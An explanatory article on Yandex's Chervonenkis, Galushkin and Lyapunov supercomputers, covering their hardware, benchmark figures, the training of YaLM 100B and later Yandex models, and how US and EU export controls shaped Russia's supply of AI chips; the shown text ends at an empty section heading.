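# Yandex's Chervonenkis supercomputer and Russian AI compute

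## The hardware of Chervonenkis, Galushkin and Lyapunov

Chervonenkis is a supercomputer that the Russian internet company Yandex built in 2021 to train machine-learning models. It contains 1,592 A100 chips, then the leading data-centre product of the American chipmaker NVIDIA. In November 2021 it entered the TOP500 at 19th place, making it the highest-ranked machine in Russia. The TOP500 ranks the world's fastest supercomputers each June and November, but only those whose owners submit a test result. Two smaller Yandex clusters with the same kind of chip, Galushkin and Lyapunov, entered the same list at 36th and 40th. In June 2026 Chervonenkis was still the top Russian entry, at 101st.

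Yandex started as a search engine in 1997. Its *Sustainability Report 2024* (2025) describes it as the largest IT company in Russia, with more than 90 services, including taxis, maps, an online marketplace and a voice assistant, Alice. The clusters serve that business, and Yandex's web page *Supercomputers* mentions their use in search results, conversation with Alice and the translation of foreign films.

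Yandex named each machine after a Russian scientist. Alexey Chervonenkis and Vladimir Vapnik developed a theory of how much data a learning algorithm needs before its success on training examples carries over to new ones. In the 1970s, Alexander Galushkin studied how to train neural networks with several layers. The mathematician Alexey Lyapunov helped found Soviet cybernetics and the theory of programming.

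Chervonenkis and Lyapunov were at Yandex's data centre in Sasovo, a town in the Ryazan region south-east of Moscow. Galushkin was in Vladimir, east of Moscow and about 200 kilometres from Sasovo. Yandex built the Sasovo site in 2012 and the Vladimir site in 2017, and Ukrainian drone strikes shut both down in October 2026.

### How the chips work together

The A100 is a GPU, a chip that does many calculations in parallel. Nebius' *Designing hardware for hosting AI-tailored GPUs* explains that GPUs grew out of 3D games, which have to recalculate millions of small shapes repeatedly. (Nebius is a cloud company that came out of the break-up of Yandex, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).) A GPU has many slower cores that work at once, while an ordinary processor has a few fast ones that work through a task in order. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers,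 and these calculations can be divided among a GPU's cores just as well as those for games.

In all three Yandex machines, each server, or node, holds eight A100 GPUs and two 64-core CPUs. In a node of this type, NVIDIA's NVLink connections let the eight GPUs exchange data directly. Between nodes, data travels over InfiniBand, a fast network whose adapters can move data straight from one server's memory to another's. Nebius' *The role of compute cluster networking for AI training and inference* explains that this direct transfer bypasses the CPUs, which would otherwise slow it down.

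A large model needs this hardware because training it takes far more memory than one GPU has. The model Yandex published in 2022 has 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). At two bytes each, they fill 200 gigabytes, and an A100 holds at most 80. Training also stores the latest correction to each parameter, a more precise copy of it, and two running averages that steady the corrections. Together with the parameters themselves, these usually take about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1.6 terabytes. That fills twenty 80-gigabyte GPUs, or two and a half nodes, not counting intermediate results. With Lyapunov's 40-gigabyte A100s, it fills forty GPUs, or five nodes.

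Twenty GPUs could hold such a model but would take years to train it. So engineers load many copies of the model onto the cluster and feed each copy different text. After every step, the cluster adds up the corrections from all the copies, and no GPU can begin the next step until that sum is ready. One slow link holds up the whole cluster, so 1,592 GPUs on an ordinary office network would sit idle most of the time.

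### Specifications

The TOP500 ranks machines by Rmax, their speed on the Linpack test (often written HPL), which times the solution of a large system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Rpeak is the hardware's theoretical maximum speed. Both are in petaflop/s (one petaflop/s is a quadrillion, or 10^15, operations per second).

The speeds and ranks below come from the TOP500. The node and chip counts, memory sizes and power figures come from Yandex and from the catalogue entries *Chervonenkis*, *Galushkin* and *Lyapunov* (all 2021) on ICT.Moscow, a technology portal supported by the Moscow government.

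| | Chervonenkis | Galushkin | Lyapunov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Sasovo | Vladimir | Sasovo |
| Nodes | 199 | 136 | 137 |
| A100 GPUs | 1,592 | 1,088 | 1,096 |
| Memory per GPU | 80 GB | 80 GB | 40 GB |
| Main memory, whole machine | 199 TB | 136 TB | 68.5 TB |
| Server maker | Yandex | Yandex | Inspur |
| Processor | AMD EPYC 7702 | AMD EPYC 7702 | AMD EPYC 7662 |
| Processor cores | 25,472 | 17,408 | 17,536 |
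| Rmax (petaflop/s) | 21.53 | 16.02 | 12.81 |
| Rpeak (petaflop/s) | 29.42 | 20.64 | 20.03 |
| Linpack efficiency (Rmax ÷ Rpeak) | 73% | 78% | 64% |
| TOP500 rank, November 2021 | 19 | 36 | 40 |
| Stated power | 583 kW | 330 kW | 323 kW |

Yandex designed the servers in Chervonenkis and Galushkin itself, around NVIDIA's HGX A100, a ready-made board with eight GPUs. For Lyapunov, it bought servers from Inspur, a Chinese manufacturer. Galushkin and Lyapunov have almost the same number of GPUs, so they seem to offer a fair comparison of the two designs. Galushkin was 25% faster on Linpack.

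I would be unfair to Inspur to leave it there, because the chips differ too.

Lyapunov's A100s have half the memory of Galushkin's, which matters in Linpack. The arithmetic grows with the cube of the number of equations, while the traffic between nodes grows only with the square, so a machine that can hold a bigger problem spends more of its time calculating. If the equations fill the GPUs' memory, Galushkin has room for about 3.3 million and Lyapunov for about 2.3 million. Some of the gap probably comes from this and some from tuning, but the published figures are not enough to work out how much comes from each.

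Six machines in the top 100 of the November 2021 list used NVIDIA's own complete servers, the DGX A100. Five of them, including NVIDIA's Selene and the University of Florida's HiPerGator AI, reached between 80% and 86% of their theoretical peak, while Sweden's Berzelius reached only 54%. Yandex's design fell a little short of what DGX A100 machines usually achieved on this test.

That is hard to reconcile with the boldest claim for Chervonenkis. Its catalogue entry at ICT.Moscow, which gives Yandex's press office as the contact, says the design let the company enlarge the cluster and train the largest models "about twice as fast as with the standard architecture". The entry does not define the standard architecture, name a model or give a training time. It also mentions the larger cluster and the faster training together, so part of the gain may come from having more GPUs. Chervonenkis has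 1.45 times as many as Lyapunov. If the comparison was with Lyapunov, which is a guess, the design and the larger memory would only have to supply a further factor of about 1.4. The claim could be true, but Yandex has not published enough for outsiders to check it.

### Linpack and AI training

Linpack is a poor guide to AI training, mainly because it uses 64-bit arithmetic. Engineers who simulate weather or airflow often need that precision, since small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. In neural network training, a little rounding does little harm because each correction is already a rough estimate from a sample of the data. Most training therefore uses arithmetic with 16 or fewer bits per number. Shorter numbers take up less memory and less of the network's capacity, and the A100 has special circuits for multiplying blocks of them. NVIDIA rates the chip at 312 teraflop/s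 (trillion operations per second) in 16-bit arithmetic, sixteen times its 64-bit rating of 19.5.

Chervonenkis has 1,592 GPUs at 312 teraflop/s each, for a total of about 497 petaflop/s, which is 23 times its Linpack score. The 3,776 GPUs in all three machines total about 1.2 exaflop/s, but they were never part of a single computer, and Galushkin is 200 kilometres from the other two.

These speeds are theoretical maximums. Well-run training on A100s typically used between a third and a half of the maximum for useful calculations, a share called utilisation. At that rate, Chervonenkis would have delivered roughly 0.17 to 0.25 exaflop/s.

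Machines with similar Linpack scores can differ greatly in how well they suit training a language model. ARCHER2, a British research machine in Edinburgh, ranked 22nd on the 2021 list, three places below Chervonenkis. Its score of 19.54 petaflop/s was only 9% lower. But it has no GPUs, and its AMD processors have no fast 16-bit mode. At best they double their speed by dropping to 32 bits, which would give ARCHER2 a peak of about 52 petaflop/s, roughly a tenth of the figure for Chervonenkis.

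A Linpack run is also much shorter than a training run. Chervonenkis would have finished its Linpack run in about half an hour if the equations filled the GPUs' memory. Training a large model takes weeks, during which chips fail, data has to arrive on time and the software has to restart from saved copies, none of which Linpack measures.

### Cores, peak speed and power

Published figures for Chervonenkis disagree with one another, and most of the disagreements have a simple cause.

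Yandex counts 25,472 cores in Chervonenkis, from 199 nodes with two 64-core processors each. The TOP500 lists 193,440 because it also counts the GPUs' internal units. An A100 has 108 of these, so a node with eight A100s has 8 × 108 + 128 = 992 "cores" by the TOP500's method. Galushkin's total, 134,912, is exactly 136 times 992. Linux Adictos mistook Chervonenkis's TOP500 figure for a count of AMD processor cores, which would mean nearly a thousand in every server.

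Chervonenkis has 199 nodes, but its core total is 195 times 992, so Yandex probably ran the test on only 195 of them. By the same reasoning, it probably used 132 of Lyapunov's 137 nodes. The peak speeds (Rpeak) support this inference, because the smaller node counts bring both machines closer to Galushkin's 151.8 teraflop/s per node. Lyapunov's figure is 151.7 with 132 nodes and 146.2 with 137, while Chervonenkis's is 150.9 with 195 nodes and 147.8 with 199. Leaving out a few nodes would not be unusual, since a single faulty server can ruin a run.

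Some press reports give the theoretical peak as the machine's speed. The Moscow Times (2025), for example, wrote that Chervonenkis "delivers 29.42 PFlop/s". That is 37% higher than the 21.53 PFlop/s the machine delivered in the test.

Yandex's power figure for Chervonenkis, 583 kilowatts, is hard to explain. NVIDIA rates this type of A100 at up to 400 watts, so 1,592 of them could draw 637 kilowatts, not counting the processors, fans and network. The figures for Galushkin and Lyapunov are even lower per GPU, at about 300 watts including all other hardware. Perhaps Yandex gave an average under ordinary load, when GPUs often draw less than their maximum. The TOP500 lists no power figure for any of the three, so it can't be used to check Yandex's numbers.

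It does list one for HiPerGator AI, coincidentally also 583 kilowatts. The core count implies that HiPerGator AI has 1,120 GPUs, which gives about 520 watts per GPU, compared with about 590 for Selene. At those rates Chervonenkis would need between 830 and 940 kilowatts under a Linpack load, which seems a safer basis for estimating its electricity use at full load. Either way, the clusters accounted for a small part of Yandex's electricity use. Its data centres used 594,159 megawatt-hours in 2024, an average of about 68 megawatts, while the stated power of all three machines totals 1.2 megawatts.

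### Cooling

Almost all the electricity a chip draws turns into heat, and Yandex relies on outside air to carry it away. Its engineers began testing this approach, known as free cooling, at the end of 2009. Yandex (2011) presented a data centre in Ivanteyevka, near Moscow, as the first of its kind in Russia. Auxiliary cooling there came on only when the outside air passed 22 °C and reached full capacity only at 31 °C. The engineers had started with a threshold of 13 °C, and each degree they raised it reduced the hours of refrigeration needed in a year. The company said the same number of servers needed half as much energy.

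Yandex then built servers that could tolerate warmer air. Its fourth-generation servers work at up to 40 °C without active cooling in the data centre, according to Russian Search News, and the company used them in its supercomputers. ICT.Moscow's *Yandex Releases the First Batch of its Own Servers* (2021) describes the systems in the supercomputers only as "similar", so the limit may be different for a node with eight GPUs. The limit may also not apply to Lyapunov, which uses Inspur servers.

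The A100 needed more power than earlier GPUs, and Nebius says its engineers had to design custom hardware to keep the chips from overheating. It says the resulting racks went into "several world-class supercomputers". Nebius does not name them, but Chervonenkis and Galushkin fit the description.

The data centres cool their server rooms with filtered outdoor air and release the heated air outside. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total power divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment. In Yandex's figures for 2022 to 2024, PUE was about 1.15 at Sasovo and about 1.12 at Vladimir, compared with roughly 1.4 at the company's older sites and a world average of 1.56 in 2024. At Sasovo, every 100 watts of computing therefore needed about 15 more for cooling, lighting and other overhead. Yandex also says its supercomputers use 30–50% less energy for computing than "servers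 with standard architecture", but again does not define the standard.

Some servers at Sasovo could not handle high temperatures, so when the outside air grew too warm in summer, the system stopped drawing it in and recirculated cooled indoor air instead. Refrigeration units that ran on natural gas provided part of that cooling. In 2024 Yandex retired a number of the modules that depended on these units, and the site's gas consumption fell by 43%. Yandex Cloud's *Infrastructure updates* describes a newer data centre near Vladimir, with a capacity of more than 40 megawatts, where outdoor air cools the racks in both winter and summer.

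## Training YaLM and later Yandex language models

Before YandexGPT and Alice AI, Yandex had YaLM ("Yet another Language Model"), a family of neural networks trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. They generate text by repeating that prediction. YaLM models generated and ranked instant answers in Yandex's search engine and handled open-ended conversation in Alice. They could also sort texts by style of speech, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Everyone is Open Sourcing their Language Models*.

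Yandex released the largest of them, YaLM 100B, on 23 June 2022. The model has 100 billion parameters, and Yandex trained it on 800 A100s for about 65 days, using 300 billion tokens drawn from 1.7 terabytes of English and Russian text. These figures come from Yandex's notes on the code, reproduced in a software registry entry, Ecosyste.ms' *yalm-100b*. Yandex's model card, *YaLM 100B*, gives the same size, chips, duration and volume of text. The Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use, and The Hindu's *Russia's Yandex opens public access to AI large language model* reported that no larger GPT-like model was open on such terms. Meta had already released the bigger OPT-175B, but only for research.

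A quarter of the training tokens came from the Pile, an open English collection, and the rest were Russian. About half of the total came from web pages in Yandex's own search index, which the engineers cut from roughly 100 terabytes to one. They removed near-duplicates, pages that were too short or too long, text that was too repetitive or too random, and whole sites such as online shops. They then trained a classifier to recognise good writing, using pages linked in Russian-language tweets with at least one reply as examples of it. News made up another 12% and books 10%, with smaller shares from Wikipedia, social media dialogues and other sources. The engineers trained the model on some of this material up to three times.

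Neither the code notes nor the model card names the cluster that trained YaLM 100B. The 800 GPUs used would fill 100 nodes, and each of Yandex's three machines had more than that, so all three were large enough. The engineers tested the finished model on four 80-gigabyte A100s, a type found in Chervonenkis and Galushkin but not in Lyapunov. This is weak evidence against Lyapunov, since a model can run on a different machine from the one that trained it. Chervonenkis is the obvious guess because it was the largest, but this is an inference.

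### Splitting the model across GPUs

The engineers used Microsoft's DeepSpeed software library and its Zero Redundancy Optimizer (ZeRO) for the training, according to Analytics India Magazine's summary of their account.

Keeping many complete copies of the model would mean storing the same 1.6 terabytes many times. ZeRO avoids this duplication by having each GPU permanently keep only a slice of the parameters, their corrections and the running averages. If the engineers spread everything evenly over 800 GPUs, each slice took up about 2 gigabytes.

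A GPU can't do much with a slice, however, so a training step with ZeRO goes like this:

1. Each GPU takes its own batch of text.
2. The GPUs send one another their slices of the first layer, so that each briefly holds the whole layer.
3. Each GPU runs its text through that layer, deletes the borrowed slices and fetches the next layer. After the last one, it compares its predictions with the real text.
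4. The GPUs go back through the layers in reverse, fetching each one again, to work out how every parameter should change.
5. They add up these corrections, and each GPU updates its own slice.

Saving memory this way adds a lot of traffic, because every GPU has to receive nearly all of the 200-gigabyte model twice in each step. If the GPUs wait for each layer to arrive, they sit idle much of the time, so the engineers had them fetch upcoming layers while they were still calculating. According to the magazine, this made training 80% faster.

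Outsiders can't check the training details in the code Yandex published. It is a stock DeepSpeed example with small changes for running the model, and Yandex warns in its notes that this is not the code that trained it.

### Speeding up and stabilising the training

A 10% gain in speed saves almost a week on a 65-day run, so the engineers looked for small gains as well as large ones. Using a profiler, which measures how long each operation takes, they found that a needlessly large multiplication at the end of the network took almost half the time. They avoided it by shrinking the table of token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens).

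Yandex also fused kernels, the small programs that a GPU runs on its data. Each kernel normally reads its input from memory and writes its result back, so combining several into one avoids the reads and writes in between. This made training almost 1.5 times as fast. Removing dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of the network to stop it memorising its examples, gave another 15% speedup. Memorising was a minor risk with this much text.

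If these gains were independent of the 80% gain from earlier fetching, together they would have made training about three times as fast, and the run would have taken about 200 days without them. The gains probably overlap, so both figures are likely to be lower.

Speed was no use if the model fell apart. YaLM 100B was prone to divergence, in which the corrections start to make the model worse and it loses what it has learned. The engineers took four measures against it:

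- **A different 16-bit format.** The older format, fp16, can't hold a number above 65,504, and a larger one turns into infinity and spoils whatever it touches. The engineers stored the parameters mainly in bf16, which covers about the same range as 32-bit numbers but keeps only two or three significant digits.
- **More precision where it mattered.** For sensitive calculations they used tf32, a 19-bit format with the same range as bf16 and eight times finer steps. The price was speed, since they put 16-bit formats at 2.5 times as fast as tf32 on an A100.
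- **Normalisation.** They rescaled the values entering each layer, and those leaving the embedding table, to a standard average and spread. This keeps large values from snowballing as they pass through the network.
- **Easier material first.** They began with easy examples and moved on to harder ones, an approach known as curriculum learning. In language models, "easy" often means short.

All four went into the same model, so it is hard to tell which of them did most of the work.

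The model's quality is hard to judge from what Yandex released. The code notes and the model card contain no benchmark scores. The training curves Yandex published show progress on its own data, so they don't allow a fair comparison with other models.

The model may have been too big for its training, which used only three tokens per parameter. DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., March 2022) had shown that about 20 gives the best result for a fixed amount of computing. By that rule, Yandex would have done better with the same computing by training a model of roughly 39 billion parameters on 775 billion tokens. The paper probably came too late to help, because a 65-day run that ended before the release must have started by mid-April.

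### How much computing YaLM 100B took

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, go into the prediction and the other four into working out the correction. For YaLM 100B that gives

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) = 1.8 × 10^23 operations.

The 800 A100s, each with a 16-bit peak of 312 teraflop/s, could have done 1.4 × 10^24 operations in 65 days. Utilisation was therefore about 13%, far below the usual third to a half. At the same utilisation, all 1,592 GPUs in Chervonenkis would have taken about 33 days to do the same training.

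Part of the shortfall may come from how it was calculated. If the 65 days include time lost to crashes and restarts, the GPUs were more efficient while they were running. Engineers also often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them, and the formula does not count this repeated work. Neither seems likely to explain the whole gap, and traffic between GPUs is an obvious possible cause of the rest.

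Two of YaLM 100B's four listed authors, Mikhail Khrushchev and Ruslan Vasilev, later worked on that traffic. Yandex (2024) released their software, YaFSDP, as an improvement on FSDP (Fully Sharded Data Parallel), a widely used tool that splits models in much the same way as ZeRO. The company advertised that YaFSDP could speed up training by up to 26% and save up to 20% of GPU resources. It put the saving for a 70-billion-parameter model at about 150 GPUs, or $0.5 million to $1.5 million a month at rental prices. The GPUs may have mattered more to Yandex than the money, because it struggled to buy new chips.

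The time YaFSDP saves depends heavily on the training job. Khrushchev, Frolov and Vasilev (2024), in *YaFSDP*, published timings for Meta's Llama models on 64 to 256 80-gigabyte A100s. With Llama 3 70B and passages of 2,048 tokens, YaFSDP cut a training step from 9.76 seconds to 7.17. With Llama 2 7B and passages of 8,192 tokens, it saved under 3%. Longer passages give the GPUs more to calculate without increasing the amount of model data they exchange, so there is less waiting for YaFSDP to remove. Yandex's 8-billion-parameter model of 2025 trained mostly on passages of up to 8,000 tokens, so YaFSDP may have saved only a few per cent there.

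### YandexGPT, Alice AI and Chinese weights

YandexGPT replaced YaLM in Alice in May 2023. Yandex trained it first on books, articles and websites, then on hundreds of thousands of well-written answers collected with the help of human trainers. Yandex said it trained the model on its "own supercomputers", the most powerful of their kind in Russia and Eastern Europe. This statement is the best documented link between the clusters and a language model, though it does not name Chervonenkis. YandexGPT 3 took over all of Alice's conversation in April 2024. That October, Yandex introduced YandexGPT 4, which could process about 60 pages of text at once, four times as much as before.

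By then, companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek in China were publishing the weights (the trained parameters) of strong models, so a developer could continue training one on text in another language instead of starting from nothing. Several Russian developers did this. *T-pro 2.0* (2025), a paper on one such Russian model, lists YandexGPT 5 Lite as an exception because Yandex did the full pre-training itself. Featherless AI's *YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B-instruct Overview* likewise describes it as trained from scratch. This applies to the small Lite model and can't be assumed of the larger YandexGPT 5 Pro.

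Alice AI LLM, which Yandex introduced in October 2025, began from another developer's weights. LLM Reference's *Alice AI Models by Yandex*, a third-party catalogue, reports that Yandex took an open model and trained it extensively on its own data, but does not identify the model. It may be Alibaba's Qwen3, whose largest open version has 235 billion parameters, exactly as many as Alice AI LLM, though the matching size doesn't prove it.

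If it was Qwen3, the attraction was that Yandex could download for free a model that would have taken Chervonenkis about nine months to train at 40% utilisation. Alibaba reported training Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, with 22 billion parameters active for each token, which comes to about 4.8 × 10^24 operations.

In September 2026 Yandex released two models it had trained from scratch. Both are mixtures of experts, which use only a small part of the network for each token. Alice AI Search Pretrain has 35 billion parameters but uses about 600 million at a time, according to Компьютерра's *«Яндекс» выложил в опенсорс собственную языковую модель* (2026). Per token, it needs less than a hundredth of the arithmetic of YaLM 100B. Since July, a tuned version has written the quick answers in Yandex's search engine, which YaLM used to write. More than 49 million people use those answers each month,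 which explains why Yandex wanted a model that needs little compute.

The other model, AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B, has 80 billion parameters and uses 3 billion at a time. According to Открытые системы's *Яндекс разместил в открытом доступе свою новую ИИ-модель* (2026), Yandex built it to test designs for a future reasoning model that will let Alice carry out tasks for users. Darth Sahara's *Яндекс открыл 80-миллиардную языковую модель, обученную с нуля* (2026) reports that Yandex had to rebuild its data because it was training a new model instead of adapting an existing one. Among other changes, the company doubled the amount of factual web text.

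In Yandex's tests, the new model beat the 235-billion-parameter Alice AI LLM in 75% of comparisons. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, it scored 50.5, compared with 50.4 for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and 38.1 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. Its lead was clearest on tests of facts that interest Russian speakers. Yandex wrote two of these tests itself, partly from its users' queries, so they cover what its customers ask about but may overstate the ability of a model built for those customers.

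Many of those customers use Chinese models anyway. Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026), citing the newspaper Kommersant, reports that Yandex's own models handled 54% of tokens on Yandex AI Studio, the company's platform for businesses, in the first half of 2026. Qwen handled 21.2% and DeepSeek 13.5%.

### What Chervonenkis could have trained

Token counts are public for three of the models Yandex trained from scratch. Featherless AI's *YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B-pretrain Overview* (2025) gives the count for YandexGPT 5 Lite.

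| Model | Released | Parameters used per token | Tokens | Operations | Days on Chervonenkis at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YaLM 100B | June 2022 | 100 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.8 × 10^23 | 10 |
| YandexGPT 5 Lite | February 2025 | 8 billion | 15.3 trillion | 7.4 × 10^23 | 43 |
| AliceAI-Foundation | September 2026 | 3 billion | 17.5 trillion | 3.2 × 10^23 | 18 |

The last row leaves out the later training stages, and mixtures of experts tend to reach lower utilisation, so 18 days is optimistic. Even at YaLM's 13% utilisation, Chervonenkis could have trained any of the three models in under five months. It is plausible that they were trained there, but not certain, since Yandex may have had newer GPUs by 2025. The documented hardware is 800 A100s for YaLM 100B, Yandex's "own supercomputers" for the first YandexGPT and 80-gigabyte A100s for the YaFSDP timings.

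Much larger training runs were not feasible. At 40% utilisation, Chervonenkis would need about 16 years to perform 10^26 operations. All three machines together would need nearly seven years, even if they could work as a single system. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

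Kaplan gave an upper limit, and the actual figures could be well below it. A training run of 10^25 operations would take about 19 months on Chervonenkis, or about eight months on the three machines together. That is slow but conceivable if Yandex needed the GPUs for nothing else. But developers run many smaller experiments before each large run, and on Chervonenkis these would have competed for the same GPUs.

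## Sanctions, export controls and Russia's supply of AI chips

Yandex could not ease that competition by ordering more GPUs from NVIDIA, because the United States cut off the legal supply of such hardware on 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Chervonenkis had entered the TOP500 three months earlier.

### What the controls stopped and what they left open

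*Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022), a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, requires a licence to send Russia anything in seven categories of the US control list, including electronics, computers and telecommunications. It also sets a policy of refusing most applications. The licence requirement covers transfers inside Russia, so a Russian company needs a US licence to sell listed hardware to another Russian company.

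NVIDIA's A100s are made in Taiwan, so a ban on shipments from the United States would not have covered them. The rule therefore also covers goods made abroad with listed American technology or software when the seller knows they will end up in Russia, even if the immediate buyer is in a third country.

Yandex could keep using the chips it already had, but repairs became harder. US law has an exception for replacing broken parts one for one, but it is not among the seven exceptions that the rule allows for Russia. The exception for software updates covers only civilian users that are subsidiaries or joint ventures of companies based in the US or a friendly country. Private companies could still receive some encryption products. Open-source software, such as the DeepSpeed library that Yandex used for YaLM, is not subject to the export rules.

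The rule provides for more lenient, case-by-case review of wholly owned subsidiaries of companies headquartered in friendly countries. Yandex's parent was registered in the Netherlands until 2024, so Yandex might have qualified, but it is doubtful that US officials would have accepted a Dutch registration as a headquarters.

The EU passed its own ban on 25 February, covering dual-use goods, a list of advanced technology, and technical assistance such as maintenance, but exempting software updates. British measures followed on 1 March and US controls on Belarus on 2 March, according to Covington's *US, UK and EU Impose Additional Sanctions and Export Controls Against Russia* (2022). Belarus mattered because it has no customs border with Russia. In April the US extended its licence requirement to the whole control list, according to Descartes' *Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)*. This changed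 little for AI chips because the February rule already covered electronics.

NVIDIA stopped selling to Russia in March 2022 and announced in October that it was closing its office there. In its *2023 Annual Report*, the company wrote that sanctions and export controls had blocked its "products, services and support" from entering the country. It also wrote that it had stopped "direct sales", a term that does not cover sales of its chips by resellers in other countries.

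On 26 August 2022, US officials told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to export the A100, its successor the H100, or any system containing either, to China or Russia. Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* (2022) quotes the company's filing. Lowenstein Sandler's *Trade Matters* (2022) calls the notice an "is informed" letter, which officials use to impose a licence requirement directly on a company when they see a risk of military use.

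This changed very little for Russia, although Fortune (2022) reported it as a move to cut both China and Russia off from high-end AI chips. NVIDIA warned that it could lose up to $400 million of sales to China, but finanzen.at (2022) noted that it already had no customers in Russia. NVIDIA soon offered Chinese buyers the A800, a version of the A100 that stayed below the new performance limits. The A800 didn't help Russia, because the February rule already covered any useful data-centre GPU.

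The US rule of October 2023 probably mattered more to Russia, although its main target was China. NVIDIA (2023) told investors that it now needed licences to send its fastest chips, and even the RTX 4090 gaming card, to dozens of other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. The rule also covered Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Armenia, which are in a customs union with Russia. Several of Russia's most likely middlemen therefore needed American permission to buy the chips, though buyers in India, Malaysia and Turkey did not. Since March 2024 the EU has also required its exporters to include a ban on resale to Russia in many contracts for sensitive goods.

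### What the rankings show

Chervonenkis's score has stayed at 21.53 petaflop/s since 2021, while its TOP500 rank fell from 19th to 25th in November 2022, 79th in June 2025 and 101st in June 2026. On the list of 16 November 2026, it was 107th, Galushkin 140th and Lyapunov 172nd, according to OpenNET's *Опубликована 68 редакция рейтинга самых высокопроизводительных суперкомпьютеров* (2026). All three were still listed although the October strikes had shut their data centres, so being listed doesn't prove that a machine is running.

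Any supercomputer that is not upgraded falls in rank, so Chervonenkis's fall is not by itself evidence that sanctions had an effect. *An Approach to Analyzing the Entries of HPC Systems in Supercomputer Ratings* (Kuleshov and Nikitenko, 2026) cites a finding that a machine's rank number doubles every year on average. At that rate, Chervonenkis would have fallen from 19th place to 608th (19 × 2^5) in the five years to November 2026, and so dropped off the list. Its rank number instead doubled about every two years, partly because fewer new machines are entering the list. TOP500 (2026) counted 27 in November, the lowest number on record.

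The lack of new Russian machines is better evidence. ICT.Moscow's *Russia Climbs to No.8 in Global Ranking of Supercomputers for Aggregate Performance* (2021) names the seven Russian machines on the November 2021 list: Yandex's three, Christofari Neo and Christofari of the state-controlled bank Sberbank, Moscow State University's Lomonosov-2, and the phone company MTS's Grom. Five years later, Lomonosov-2 and Grom had dropped off the list and no new Russian machines had replaced them. But Russia's presence was also erratic before the war. It had twelve machines on the list in 2012 and only two in 2020, so 2021 was an unusually good year to start counting from.

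Kazakhstan's Alem.Cloud supercomputer scored 20.48 petaflop/s in June 2026, 95% of Chervonenkis's result, and ranked three places below it in both TOP500 lists that year. Judging by its TOP500 core count, Alem.Cloud has only 464 GPUs. They are H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory, and each is about three times as fast as an A100 in 16-bit arithmetic. A second Kazakh machine, AI-Farabium, has about 400 GPUs. Both machines should have needed US licences under the October 2023 rule, so Kazakhstan's advantage over Russia was that it had permission to buy the chips.

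The table compares these machines with others in the region. The GPU counts for Christofari Neo and the foreign machines are inferred from core counts, and the 16-bit speeds come from NVIDIA's ratings.

| Machine | Country | GPUs | Linpack (petaflop/s) | 16-bit peak (petaflop/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chervonenkis | Russia | 1,592 A100 | 21.53 | 497 |
| Alem.Cloud | Kazakhstan | 464 H200 | 20.48 | 459 |
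| AI-Farabium | Kazakhstan | 400 H200 | 17.93 | 396 |
| Galushkin | Russia | 1,088 A100 | 16.02 | 339 |
| Christofari Neo | Russia | 792 A100 | 11.95 | 247 |
| digital.uz | Uzbekistan | 128 B200 | 4.45 | 288 |

NVIDIA built the B200, the generation after the H200, mainly for low-precision work, so Linpack scores understate its speed at that work even more than they do the A100's. The Uzbek machine, with 128 B200s, has a fifth of Chervonenkis's Linpack score but more than half of its 16-bit speed.

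### Russian machines outside the TOP500

The TOP500 understates Russian computing power because the owners of newer machines have not submitted results. Moscow State University started its MSU-270 in 2023 and has never submitted it to the list. www1.ru (2025) described the machine as the country's most powerful computing system, at 400 petaflop/s, which appears to be nearly nineteen times the speed of Chervonenkis.

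Tom's Hardware's *Russian 400 AI PetaFLOPS Supercomputer for AI Comes Online* gives the performance of Moscow State University's MSU-270 as 400 "AI" petaflops, meaning low-precision arithmetic. Chervonenkis has 497 petaflop/s at 16 bits. If the university also meant 16 bits, MSU-270 is about a fifth slower than Chervonenkis. If it meant 8 bits, the gap is much wider. Reaching 400 petaflop/s would take about 400 H100s at 16 bits or about 200 at 8 bits, but the university did not say which chips it used or where they came from.

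A TOP500 entry normally names the chip, so an owner who bought restricted chips through middlemen could expose those middlemen by submitting one. This could explain why Russian entries stop in 2021, although no owner has given it as the reason.

Moscow State University compiles the Top50, a national list of supercomputers. Kuleshov and Nikitenko, who work at the university, call it the most complete source on Russian systems. Chervonenkis ranked first in the September 2022 edition, followed by Galushkin and Lyapunov, according to ICT.Moscow's *Yandex Supercomputers Top Ranking of CIS Computer Systems* (2022).

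Some Russian machines are clearly smaller than Chervonenkis. One Russian bank has a cluster of 22 H100 nodes, which would have about a third of Chervonenkis's 16-bit speed if each node has eight GPUs. HSE University upgraded its cHARISMa cluster in December 2025 and planned to open a second machine, mainly for AI, by the end of 2026, but both are harder to compare with Chervonenkis.

Sberbank is the most likely owner of a larger system. In November 2025 it released GigaChat 3 Ultra, a model with 702 billion parameters that uses 36 billion of them per token, and said it had trained the model from scratch. Training on ten trillion tokens, a modest amount for a model that size, would have taken Christofari Neo about eight months at 40% utilisation, with no time for experiments or the bank's other work. Sberbank may have accepted such a long run, but it probably has GPUs that aren't on any public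 list.

Chervonenkis was the largest Russian cluster with a published chip count. Determining whether it was the largest of all would require knowing where the imported chips went.

### Parallel imports, rented GPUs and Russian chips

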